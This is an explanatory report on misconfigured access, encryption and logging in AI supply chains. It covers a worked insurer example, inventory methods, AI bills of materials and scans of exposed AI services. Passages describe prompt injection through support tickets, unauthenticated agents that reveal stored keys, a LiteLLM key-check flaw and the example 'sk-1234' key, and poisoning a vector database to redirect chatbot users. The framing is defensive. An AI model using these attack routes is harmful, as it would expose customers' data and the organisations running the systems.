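# Misconfigured access controls, encryption and logging in AI supply chains

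## AI supply chains and what counts as a misconfiguration

An AI supply chain is the set of data, software libraries, models, APIs and pipelines that an organisation uses to build and run an AI system, whoever owns them. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A pipeline is a series of automated jobs, such as fetching packages, testing a program and releasing it. A company that puts a support chatbot on its website has usually written only a small part of the software that runs when a customer types a question. The language model belongs to a provider, the storage belongs to a cloud company, and much of the code comes from developers the company does not know.

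Nearly all of these parts have settings that control who may connect and what they may read. One wrong setting can give an outsider access to customer data without their breaking any code. Many organisations have a poor understanding of their own supply chain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, found that 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of theirs. Only 18 people answered that survey, so the figure is at most illustrative.

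Published lists of the parts of an AI supply chain differ. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from national cyber security agencies, lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* by Palo Alto Networks, which sells tools for checking AI systems, lists data, libraries, APIs and pipelines. The second list omits chips and people but is more useful for finding misconfigurations.

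An organisation mostly keeps its data under its own control, on rented storage. This covers training examples, the documents a running model searches, and records of what people asked it. The same sentence from a customer's letter can easily be in several of these places at once.

Outside volunteers or companies write libraries, and the organisation downloads them from a public registry. A library normally holds no customer data, but its code runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it. It therefore deserves suspicion, as does a model file downloaded from a public site.

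Model providers run some APIs, and the organisation runs others to connect a model to its internal systems. Both kinds mainly hold credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that prove an identity) and any text passing through them.

An organisation's engineers usually run its build pipelines, often on a hosted service. Plexal and GCSCC count these pipelines among the "grey zones" of the supply chain, where control is unclear, because they fetch packages from public registries, often update automatically, and may have a different team or vendor running each stage. A pipeline needs credentials for every system it connects to.

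### Settings, flaws, malicious code and prompt injection

A misconfiguration is a setting that lets a component do or reveal more than its owner intended, even though the code works as written. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *misconfiguration* is broader, covering any incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. The owner's intention matters because it is often impossible to tell from the setting alone whether it is wrong. For example, making a storage folder publicly readable is correct if it holds press photographs, but exposes private information if it holds medical letters.

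If someone leaves the login switched off on a server that lets a chatbot look up support tickets, that is a misconfiguration, and switching the login on fixes it. If the login works but the server's code pastes ticket numbers into a system command without checking them, an attacker can submit a crafted "number" that runs a command of their choosing. That is a software flaw and needs a patch.

A malicious component is code written to do harm. In 2022 attackers uploaded a Python package called "torchtriton" to the public registry PyPI. It mimicked a real component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and stole data from users' machines, according to Plexal and GCSCC. The attack involved no coding error. The remedy is to remove the package and replace every credential it could have read.

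Prompt injection can work without a bug or a bad package. A customer writes an instruction to the model in a ticket, and the model follows it. The closest older category is probably "software feature misuse", which *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010) lists alongside software flaws and configuration issues. In this kind of misuse, an attacker violates the assumption of trust behind a useful feature. The paper's test for telling misuse from misconfiguration still works. A setting that changes only security is a configuration matter, while one that turns the whole feature on or off points to misuse. Requiring a login on the ticket server is therefore a configuration matter, while taking ticket lookup away from the model removes the feature, which points to misuse.

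The evidence needed to prove a problem exists depends on which type it is. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent's Zhuque Lab, that reading source code cannot in general prove that a server is open to strangers. Safe and unsafe installations may have identical code, so somebody has to inspect the running installation. The four problems also interact. For example, permission settings limit what a model can do when it obeys an injected instruction.

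NIST normally uses "vulnerability" for both software flaws and configuration issues, but one of its product-validation programmes uses it for software flaws only. A supplier who reports "no known vulnerabilities" may therefore not have checked any configuration settings.

### When the maker ships the wrong setting

It is hard to say whether an insecure default counts as a misconfiguration. MITRE's *CWE-1188*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a default that is insecure as delivered and that the installer is meant to change. According to MITRE, developers choose such defaults to make a product easy to use out of the box, assuming that an administrator will secure it later.

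Mage AI, an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines, shipped with a misconfiguration that Microsoft described in a May 2026 blog post. The official package for installing Mage AI on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a group of machines) exposed a web page to the internet with no login. Anyone who visited the page could run commands with what amounted to administrator rights over the whole group of machines. The code worked as written, and the exposure came from the default settings.

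It is unclear whether Mage AI had a vulnerability or its users misconfigured it. *CVE-2025-2129 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists an insecure default in version 0.9.75. The entry does not identify the setting, but it is quite likely the one that left authentication off. NVD marks the issue "Disputed" because Mage AI, after seven months of messages from the researcher who reported it, declined to accept it as a valid vulnerability or to fix it. Six months later, version 0.9.78 turned authentication on by default, a change that Mage AI's *OSS changelog* (2025) lists alongside some display fixes. Microsoft says it had also reported the problem.

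Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially defaults that permit direct exploitation. They may exempt a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. They should not treat an authorised user's well-documented change from the default as a vulnerability. Mage AI's open page looks like a vulnerability under these rules.

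A vendor's stated intentions can affect whether an insecure default counts as a vulnerability. Ray is an open-source system for spreading AI computation over many machines. Its management interfaces accepted jobs from anyone who could reach them unless the user turned authentication on. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE entry for that default was rejected in December 2025, partly because it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. An older, disputed NVD entry records the vendor's position that Ray belongs only on a strictly controlled network. According to Ray's documentation, authentication is now on by default for every cluster from version 2.61.

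An insecure default can be both a vulnerability and a misconfiguration for whoever runs the software. The maker may have a duty to provide a safer default, but the owner still has a setting that reveals more than intended and can change it today. This report therefore counts insecure defaults as misconfigurations, regardless of their CVE status. Waiting for a CVE number would be a mistake because NVD leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default, and a scanner that only compares version numbers with the CVE list could miss an open Ray cluster.

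Microsoft uses a narrower term, "exploitable misconfiguration", for the dangerous cases, which combine public exposure (such as a web page or API reachable from the internet) with missing or weak authentication and authorisation. Mage AI's default had both. A database with no password on a private network lacks authentication but isn't publicly exposed until someone makes it reachable from the internet. Microsoft drew its examples from the data of Defender for Cloud, a product it sells that looks for such exposures. The definition is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it excludes misconfigurations that involve no public exposure, such as an account with excessive permissions, unencrypted storage or a missing log.

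### What the settings do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, using a password, key or token, while authorisation determines what that party may do. A system can identify users correctly and still give them far too much access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, supports authorisation but does not enforce it, as Microsoft notes, so each installation depends on whoever set it up. Some MCP servers also carry out every request with the server's own rights instead of the user's. A junior employee who is allowed to see only ten tickets can then use the server to retrieve every ticket it can access.

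Encryption at rest scrambles stored data so that someone who copies the disk or the raw files cannot read them without a key. Encryption in transit does the same for data travelling between machines. Encryption and authentication cannot substitute for each other. For example, Ray's token, which never expires, is sent in the header of each web request, so anyone listening on an unencrypted network connection can read the token and then use it.

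*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, calls the third state data in processing. To answer a question about a letter, a model provider normally has to handle the letter's text in readable form, however well the insurer encrypted it beforehand.

Logging records who did what and when. In AI systems the record often includes the full text of prompts and answers.

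### Four conditions for a successful read

An outsider reads data from a component only if all of the following hold:

1. The outsider can reach the component over a network.
2. The component accepts the request as coming from someone.
3. That identity may read the data.
4. The data can be decrypted for that identity.

The read fails if any one of these conditions is not met. The "someone" in the second condition may be a named employee, a service identity (an account that software uses, with its own permissions), or anyone at all, if the owner has allowed requests without credentials. The component cannot distinguish a thief using a stolen key from the key's owner.

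The fourth condition adds little to the third, because cloud storage generally decrypts a file automatically for any request it has authorised. Encryption at rest becomes a real obstacle to an outsider who has met the third condition when reading the file also requires separate permission to use a customer-managed key, meaning an encryption key whose use and revocation the cloud customer controls.

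The conditions apply to each component separately, so attackers can get around a well-protected store by going through another component. If the letters are closed to strangers but a server with permission to read them accepts requests from anyone, a stranger can get the letters through the server. Security teams call such a chain of settings and permissions an attack path. The conditions are slightly different for other kinds of harm. Someone who wants to run a model at another company's expense has to reach the API, be accepted and have permission to use it, but doesn't need to decrypt anything.

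Logging is not on the list because a lack of logging does not itself let an outsider in, though without it no one can tell afterwards that an outsider got in. A log of prompts and answers is also a store of data, so the same four conditions apply to it. Plexal and GCSCC list uncontrolled logging of sensitive requests and responses among the risks of connecting AI systems to users.

### An invented insurer

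Suppose a customer asks an insurer's support assistant about a claim. The assistant searches a vector database, which stores embeddings, numerical representations of text that let a program find passages close in meaning to the question. An AI gateway, a server that passes requests to several model providers and holds their keys, sends the question and the passages to one of two providers. If the model needs the customer's ticket, it calls a tool server, which can read and update the ticket system. A log records the exchange.

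The insurer uses two more components to develop the assistant. One is a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code with its results. A data scientist uses it to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from the letters. The other is a build pipeline, which assembles each new version of the assistant from the insurer's code and a set of Python packages.

| Component | Kind | Who runs it | What it holds |
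|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | Data | The insurer, on rented cloud storage | 40,000 customer letters |
| Vector database | Data | The insurer | Embeddings of the letters, with the passages themselves |
| AI gateway | API | The insurer | Keys for two model providers |
| Providers' APIs | API | Two outside companies | Prompts and answers, for as long as each provider keeps them |
| Tool server | API | The insurer | A credential for the ticket system |
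| Fine-tuning notebook | Pipeline | A data scientist at the insurer | Sample letters, code, a cloud credential |
| Build pipeline and its Python packages | Pipeline and libraries | The insurer, using code by outsiders | Credentials for releasing the assistant |
| Log of prompts and answers | Data | The insurer | Customers' questions and the passages sent with them |

A cancer diagnosis mentioned in one customer's letter is stored first in the bucket, then also in the vector database and possibly in the notebook. When somebody asks a related question, the diagnosis passes through the gateway to a provider and is recorded in the log. If the insurer locks the bucket perfectly but leaves the vector database open without a password, a stranger can still read the diagnosis.

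### From cloud posture to AI posture

Checking eight components by hand is feasible once, but settings change every week, and larger companies have thousands of them. Posture tools automate the work by repeatedly inspecting settings and reporting those that break a rule. The first type, cloud security posture management (CSPM), compares the network rules, access policies and encryption settings in cloud accounts with a benchmark. Data security posture management (DSPM) came next and starts from the data, identifying which stores hold sensitive records and who can access them. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) came last and applies the approach to models, training data, notebooks and the connections between them.

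The boundaries are blurry. Palo Alto Networks says CSPM ensures that the cloud resources under an AI system have correct settings, while AI-SPM checks the models and data pipelines on top. But it also says AI-SPM should find improper encryption, logging, authentication and authorisation settings, and a CSPM tool would read those same settings on the insurer's bucket. The company also includes prompt monitoring and defence against poisoned training data in AI-SPM, though neither is a matter of configuration.

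Sherman's analysis suggests that configuring AI systems securely is mostly familiar work. Sherman found that existing practice on access controls, encryption and monitoring could mitigate many of the risks to AI data, with poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in models the clearest exceptions. If so, the added value of an AI-SPM tool for checking settings is mainly that it can identify which bucket supplies data to which chatbot, which a general cloud tool may be unable to do.

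## Listing every component and connection

The insurer can only check the components it knows about. Its table of eight components is complete because the insurer is a made-up example. A real security engineer usually starts with an old diagram and a few names, and has to find the rest. The inventory also has to cover connections, because attackers use them to move from one component to another.

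### Finding the components

The quickest place to start is the cloud provider's management interface. With a read-only credential, a program can list every storage bucket, database, virtual machine and managed AI service in an account, along with their settings. At the insurer, this list would include the letters' bucket and, if the data scientist uses the cloud company's notebook service, the notebook. It would show the size of the machine running the vector database, but not the software on it. It would omit laptops, other companies' services and anything in an account the program hasn't been given access to.

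Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) contains an example of such a gap. Orca sells security posture tools, and the report draws on its customers' cloud accounts. The ten most-deployed models in the report's ranking are all OpenAI models running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Orca explains that Anthropic's Claude is absent because customers reach it through Anthropic's own API or Amazon's Bedrock service, which do not produce the deployment records behind the ranking. Anyone who used the ranking as an inventory would wrongly conclude that no customer used Claude.

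A scanner can inspect a virtual machine by having the cloud provider copy the machine's disk and then reading the copy. Vendors call this "agentless" scanning because nobody has to install a monitoring program, or agent, on the machine. The copy reveals packages, model files and configuration files, so it should identify the insurer's vector database, gateway and tool server if they run on rented machines. *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, a product page from Wiz, another seller of posture tools, overstates agentless coverage by calling it "immediate and comprehensive". A nightly scan misses a machine that a pipeline creates at noon and deletes ten minutes later. The scanner may also lack the key to an encrypted disk, and finding a package on a disk doesn't show that it has run recently.

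Source code is often the best place to find outside model providers. An engineer can search the company's repositories for providers' addresses, model names and AI packages, and read the dependency files, which list the libraries a program needs. This can find a component before it is released. It also turns up abandoned experiments, and it misses code that never reached a repository, such as a notebook on a laptop. Dependency files can also be incomplete for Python, the usual language for AI work. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) points out that Python code can use any library installed on the machine, even if no file declares it.

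Network records show which machines contacted which addresses, and identity records show which accounts signed in to what. They are the best evidence that someone uses a connection. The insurer's firewall records might show a machine in the claims department contacting a third model provider that nobody had mentioned. Its sign-in records might show that 14 employees have linked their work accounts to an AI note-taking app. These records would not show what the employees sent or why. They also would not include someone pasting a letter into a chatbot at home from a personal account, or any connection that was idle during the period covered.

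The remaining method is to ask staff, who can tell you what a component is for, who looks after it, and what is on their own laptops. A monthly payment to an AI company in someone's expense claims also strongly suggests that they use its service. But staff forget components, and they hide them if they expect trouble.

The insurer cannot check the settings of a service it does not know about, so its first concern with unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, is to get those services into the inventory. Wiz argues that shadow AI is hardest to eliminate when developers can easily get unapproved tools and have no clear route to approved ones. If so, the insurer will probably get more honest answers about unapproved tools if it offers to review and approve them than if it starts with discipline.

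Comparing the results of different methods gives a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Suppose technical searches find 20 AI services and staff name 15, with 10 on both lists. Staff named half of the services the searches found, so if they also named about half of all services, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because well-known services tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

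### How many services organisations run, and how many they miss

Among Orca's customers that use cloud AI services, 55.3% run four or more types of service and 19.6% run seven or more. Three organisations use all 18 types that Orca tracks. The data come from the production systems of more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026. These organisations already pay for cloud security, so they may not be typical. The figures count types of service, so a company running 30 chatbots on one service counts the same as a company running one chatbot.

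Orca also reports that the average organisation whose AI searches its own documents, as the insurer's does, operates 3.78 vector databases. That figure is probably too high. It equals the sum of the adoption rates for seven products divided by the 64% of AI adopters that have any of them, and one of the seven, FAISS, is a software library that developers can install without running a database.

Figures on what organisations cannot see are weaker. Wiz reports that at least 81% of organisations use managed AI services, at least 90% run AI software themselves, and 25% cannot see which AI services are running. It attributes these figures to two of its own reports, *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* and *AI Security Readiness*, and gives no sample size alongside them. The 25% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show how many services are hidden. It could easily be too low if it relies on self-reporting,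 because a company unaware of a service may believe it sees everything.

Orca cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training company, in which 5% of security leaders did not know whether AI agents were running in their organisation. Orca itself found an average of about 21 approved document-search pipelines per customer on Amazon's Bedrock, but says that unapproved ones built elsewhere could be far more numerous. Orca and Wiz both sell tools for finding hidden services. The evidence supports the claim that many organisations run several AI services and that some do not know which, but it does not support a precise estimate of how many they miss.

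### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. It can supply part of an inventory, especially for third-party components.

The main formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that standards for ordinary software do not capture everything an AI system needs, such as where its datasets came from. Later versions of both formats added fields for this information. A CycloneDX file can record a model's name, version, supplier and licence, and attach a model card with its training datasets, settings and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for models and datasets, and the dataset profile includes fields for how the data was collected and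 how confidential it is. GitHub's built-in export, as Bhuiyan and colleagues describe it, uses the older SPDX 2.3, which lacks those profiles.

Official guidance on what to include is recent. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which groups its recommended contents into seven clusters:

- information about the list itself
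- the system as a whole
- models
- datasets
- infrastructure
- security properties
- performance indicators

The most useful elements for an inventory are the data flows between components, including outside APIs, and each dataset's origin and sensitivity. The guidance is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with foreign partners in July 2026. It covers all software, including AI, but adds no elements specific to AI. It asks whoever writes an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

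These lists do not show live settings. Two installations can have identical lists, just as they can have identical source code, when only one of them requires a password. The G7 guidance includes an element for security controls, such as encryption, access controls and API authentication, but it holds only a description by whoever wrote the list, so it cannot show that an administrator later switched off the login. CISA lets authors include configuration files, but also lets them leave out everything that is not code. A signature proves who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. The G7 group warns that an AI bill of materials is not sufficient on its own.

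### How complete are generated lists?

In tests, software bills of materials (SBOMs) for Python projects contained many errors, although CISA's guidance on ordinary software states that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". Bhuiyan and colleagues compared the output of four tools with reference lists for 200 projects in each of three languages. In Python, the best tool, Microsoft's, found 66.4% of the components, and only 44.4% of the entries it produced were correct. It found 98.4% of the components in Java, so much of the difficulty comes from how Python projects declare what they use.

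*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reported much worse results for what appears to be the same Microsoft tool, which found 24.4% of packages and was correct in 14.5% of its entries. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two teams built their reference lists differently. It is often unclear how many layers of indirect dependencies a complete list should include.

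A missing file can also make a list useless. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, produced an empty list when a JavaScript or Rust project had no lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. Someone could easily take an empty list to mean that the program has no dependencies.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report the largest test of generated lists for models. They ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The mean completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. Even these scores overstate completeness, because every file earned 20 points for fields that the format requires.

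Only 39.35% of the lists named a dataset. Almost every list had a description, but only 211, or 0.22%, had one that was more than placeholder text. The fields for intended use and the use of sensitive personal information were empty in every list. Intended use is a standard heading in model cards, so its absence from every list is probably due to the generator as well as poor documentation. The test covers single public models, and a list for the insurer's whole system would also need to include its private data and the connections between components.

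Recording a model's details during training may work better than reconstructing them later. *AIGen* (2026) combined records from the training process with descriptions written by a small language model. Its own developers rated 91% of 124 generated fields as perfect or good, but they tested only eight projects.

A parts list can also differ from what is installed on the machine. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) reports a test in which a scan based on the parts list found no vulnerabilities, while a scan of the installed Python environment found one in PyTorch. For a Python system, comparing the parts list with the installed packages is worthwhile before relying on either.

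### Two records from the insurer's inventory

The records below combine the results of the searches with what staff told the engineer.

| Field | Vector database | Tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of support engineering | Unknown; the developer who built it has left |
| Data held | Embeddings of 40,000 letters, with the passages | Stores nothing; can read and update every ticket |
| Who connects | Assistant (reads); indexing job (writes) | Assistant |
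| Credential used | A separate service identity for each | One ticket-system token, shared by all users |
| Public or not | Owner says no; not yet checked | Unknown |
| Upstream source | Letters' bucket; a provider's embedding model | Ticket system; open-source server package |
| Sensitivity | Health data, inherited from the letters | Health data, inherited from the tickets |
| Found by | Disk snapshot, code search | Network records |

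Entering "unknown" is more useful than leaving a field blank, because it shows that someone still needs to find the answer, whereas a blank could mean "no", "not applicable" or "nobody looked". The entry on public access separates what the owner believes from what a check has confirmed. The credential field should identify the token without containing it.

The insurer should restrict access to the inventory itself. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can forge AI bills of materials, and that overly detailed ones can help them choose targets. An inventory that includes credentials and connections would help them even more.

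### Following the letters

Data lineage is a record of where data came from and which other stores contain copies of it or material derived from it. A cautious rule is to classify each store as at least as sensitive as its most sensitive source, unless someone has shown that processing removed the sensitive content. The letters contain diagnoses, so the vector database starts with the same classification as the bucket.

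Embeddings are long lists of numbers, so a scanner that searches for names or medical terms would find nothing in them. But Orca notes that researchers have partly reconstructed original text from embeddings. The insurer's database is even easier to exploit, because it also stores the passages in readable form.

Without the upstream entry, the engineer might overlook the connection to the company running the embedding model. To create the embeddings, the indexing job sent that company the text of all 40,000 letters, including those that no customer's question has ever retrieved. The lineage should also include the fine-tuned model, because it learned from sample letters.

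Each location needs its own check. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that leaks from model weights, document stores and logs require different defences. For example, training a model not to memorise the letters does not stop a stranger from searching the vector database. The insurer also needs lineage to delete data. If a customer asks it to erase a letter, removing the letter from the bucket leaves its passages in the vector database and perhaps in the notebook and the log.

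## Checking whether services and data stores are open to strangers

For each component in the inventory, the insurer's engineer needs to know whether a stranger can reach it over the internet and whether it responds to a stranger's requests. These are the first two of the four conditions for a successful read. Both are fairly easy to test, because the engineer can send the same requests a stranger would and look at the reply.

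### Running the test

The engineer first lists every public address the insurer has. The cloud account shows most of them, including those of storage buckets, hosted databases and load balancers, which pass internet traffic on to a service. Certificate logs contain more. When a company gets an encryption certificate for a web address, the issuer normally records the address in a public log, which anyone can search for names beginning with "ai" or "llm". Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the security company Intruder used these logs to find just over 2 million machines with such names.

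The engineer has to run the test from outside the insurer's network, because a firewall may allow connections from the office and block all others. The engineer also needs permission. The insurer can authorise tests of its own systems, but the model providers' APIs belong to other companies, and cloud companies have rules about what their customers may test. In many countries it can be a crime to try a key on someone else's server without permission, even if the key is printed in a public manual.

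Testers should send each address three requests: one with no credentials, one with any example key from the product's documentation, and one with a made-up key. The made-up key would have exposed a serious flaw, since patched, in LiteLLM, a popular open-source AI gateway. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, a report from Wiz, found that LiteLLM's MCP interface had its own login code, separate from the main one. If a key failed the check, the code treated it as meant for some other service and let the request through, so even a single letter worked as a key. This was a software flaw rather than a misconfiguration, but the same test catches both. Testers should also check every interface of a service separately, because each may have its own login code.

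A refusal means the component is closed to that particular request. No reply may mean a firewall blocked the request or the service was down, so the engineer should try again later. If the component answers, it is best to request as little information as possible, such as the names of the collections in a vector database, which proves access without copying anyone's documents. The security company Bitsight used a similar approach in a 2025 scan of MCP servers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its researchers sent the protocol's standard opening message, noted which servers accepted it without authentication, and in many cases could retrieve the full list of tools.

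Storage buckets need two checks because listing files and reading them are separate permissions. Mysterium VPN describes buckets set to public listing, where anyone who knows or guesses the address can see every file name and often download the files. Even when public listing is off, someone who knows a file's exact name may still be able to download it. To test this, the engineer can upload a harmless file and try to download it from outside.

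A general-purpose scanner can help, but it may not identify the software it finds. Yang and colleagues point out that mainstream scanners largely lack signatures for AI software and mostly check for other kinds of fault, such as injection flaws. Such a scanner could report an open port on the insurer's machine without identifying the vector database behind it.

The engineer then repeats the requests from inside the network. For four of the insurer's components, the results might be as follows.

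| Component | Reply from outside | Reply from inside | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | Refuses the listing and the test file | Same | Closed to strangers |
| Vector database | None | Lists its collections without a password | No authentication, but not public |
| AI gateway | Refuses an empty request, accepts the example key | Same | Exploitable misconfiguration |
| Tool server | Lists its tools to anyone | Same | Exploitable misconfiguration |

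The vector database isn't public, as its owner said, but an attacker who took over the gateway's machine would be inside the network, where nothing protects the 40,000 letters.

### Why AI components end up open

Some AI tools require no login because their makers expected them to run on a trusted network. Chroma, an open-source vector database, has authentication turned off by default. UpGuard (2025), a company that sells security monitoring, compares it with Elasticsearch, an older search database. Elasticsearch's makers also left authentication out, because they considered it the job of the web application in front of the database. Strangers can bypass that application if somebody gives the database a public address, perhaps to let a colleague use it from home. Elasticsearch's makers changed the default after frequent leaks.

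Other tools are open because their makers wanted them to work within minutes of installation. Marr found that many projects logged new users into a powerful account without asking for a password, and that some had fixed passwords in their setup examples. LiteLLM's setup guide still used an example administrator key on September 9, 2026, above a comment telling operators to replace it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026).

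Setting an administrator key in LiteLLM also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway started without a key gave every visitor full administrator rights. Refusing to start would have been safer. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake such as a missing key, so operators shouldn't expect to learn about this problem from a CVE.

An installer can also create the public address itself, as Mage AI's Kubernetes package did.

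### Public by default, or only missing a login

Of the three applications in Microsoft's May 2026 post, only Mage AI was public by default, and Microsoft saw attackers exploiting installations left public.

By default, the other two applications lack authentication but are not public. One is kagent, an open-source framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes. If someone exposes it, a stranger can ask its agents, in ordinary English, to start programs with high privileges or reveal the API keys it stores. The other is AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building groups of agents. Microsoft shows a publicly exposed copy that displayed the keys for linked AI services in plain text.

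AutoGen Studio and kagent become exposed when somebody gives them a public address after installation, so a check from outside on installation day would find nothing reachable. The inside test would find the missing login, and the insurer could fix it before anyone added the public address.

Microsoft also reports that 15% of remote MCP servers (those that clients reach over a network) are "severely insecure" and give unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and operations. The open servers it observed gave access to ticketing systems, HR systems and private code. The figure comes from customers of Defender for Cloud, and Microsoft does not say how many servers it covers. It is decent evidence that open tool servers are common among those customers, but the share among MCP servers in general may be very different.

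### What internet scans have found

Several security companies have counted open AI services across the internet, and the table gives their results for six products. Wiz counted the LiteLLM gateways in February 2026, UpGuard counted the Chroma databases in April 2025, and Intruder counted the rest. Ollama runs models on the owner's hardware, Langflow and Flowise are tools for building AI applications, and Open WebUI is a chat page.

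| Product | Found on the internet | Open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | 1,170 | 406 | 35% |
| Ollama | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | About 32% |
| LiteLLM | 3,074 | 294 | 9.6% |
| Langflow | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Default settings probably explain much of the variation between products. Chroma leaves authentication off unless the user enables it, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, describes Ollama as having no authentication and an interface that accepts changes. But the companies defined "open" differently, so small differences between products mean little.

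For LiteLLM, "open" means the gateway accepted the example key. The Hacker News reports that 191 of the 294 open gateways had no key set and would have accepted anything. The other 103, or 3.4% of the total, had a working login but still used the example key. A missing key was therefore the more common mistake, although the headlines were about the example key.

A second LiteLLM scan, in August, found more than 85,000 gateways, nearly thirty times as many as in February. Wiz thinks most of them were test systems or honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. The February sample may also include some decoys, and any made to look carelessly configured would raise the share of gateways that appear open.

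The Ollama figure comes from sending the word "Hello" to servers that listed a model. About 31% of them answered. Marr compares this with 18% in a September 2025 Cisco study and concludes that the problem is growing. The comparison is weak because Cisco's percentage seems to depend on how many servers had a model loaded, so it could rise without any change in how many lacked a login. According to Tailscale, which sells private networking software, the Cisco study found just over 1,100 exposed servers, and about 20% of them had models available to strangers. The other 80% had no models but could still be manipulated, including by uploading untrusted models.

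Intruder's figure may also be too low. Under insecurestack's test, an Ollama server needs fixing if it lists its models without a credential, because a stranger can probably also delete those models or create new ones with different instructions. The servers that didn't respond to "Hello" would also have been open if they listed their models without a credential.

UpGuard counted a Chroma database as open only if it returned data. The other two-thirds either refused the request or were empty, so some of them must also have been open, unless every empty one had a login. Most of the 406 databases it counted as open held little of value, such as experiments or hotel opening hours. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* describes one exception, a database run by a tiny Russian company on a server in Estonia. It contained personal data about designers who worked with Canva, a large Australian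 design company. Canva could have missed this exposure even after checking all of its own settings.

An open database may let strangers change data as well as read it. UpGuard demonstrated on its own Chroma database how an attacker could replace correct documents with ones that send a chatbot's users to the attacker's website. At the insurer, a stranger with write access could make the assistant give customers a false phone number for claims.

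*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports the most alarming figure, which is that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. This figure is also the hardest to interpret. An HTTP gate rejects a visitor before the web server sends any page, but many applications instead send a normal page with a login form, and a scan that looks only for HTTP gates would count them as having none. Intruder's result for Open WebUI suggests that this could make a large difference, since only 24 of more than 12,000 installations lacked authentication. The 98% without a gate are worth checking further, but the share that is really open could be far lower.

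Scans also give little indication of how serious each exposure is, because they usually don't show whose server it is, whether its records are real, or whether the owner meant it to be public. Mysterium VPN indexed 535,480 publicly listable storage buckets from file names and other metadata, and some of those buckets presumably hold material that their owners want people to download. Intruder's scan missed any machine whose owner had given it an unremarkable name. The insurer can avoid most of these problems on its own systems, because it knows what each component is for and can look inside.

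### Databases that strangers are supposed to reach

Some databases normally reply to strangers. Supabase, a hosted database service, lets an app in a customer's browser connect directly to the database using a public key. Anyone can find this key in the website's code, and Supabase's *Aikido* page describes that as expected. Row-level security, a set of rules that the database applies to each record in a table, protects the data.

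Suppose the insurer stored its tickets in Supabase. A sensible rule would let logged-in customers read only the tickets with their own customer number. A customer who requested every ticket would then receive only their own, perhaps three out of 9,000. If the developer forgot the rule but gave anonymous visitors permission to use the table, the same request would return all 9,000 tickets to anyone with the public key.

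Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, made this mistake. Its website contained the public key, as designed, but its database had no effective row-level rules, so outsiders could read and change the tables.

The mistake is common. UpGuard reported in September 2026 that it had found 16,326 Supabase databases with readable tables. Antipov (2026) describes the method in Russian in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*. The researchers collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase, looked for the public key in each site's code, and requested a table called "users". If there was no such table, the database sometimes returned the name of another as a suggestion.

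Dividing the two numbers gives about 5%, but this is a rough figure because several domains can share a database and some of the 300,000 may not have used Supabase. The method would also miss a database whose open table had an unusual name, unless the database returned that name as a suggestion.

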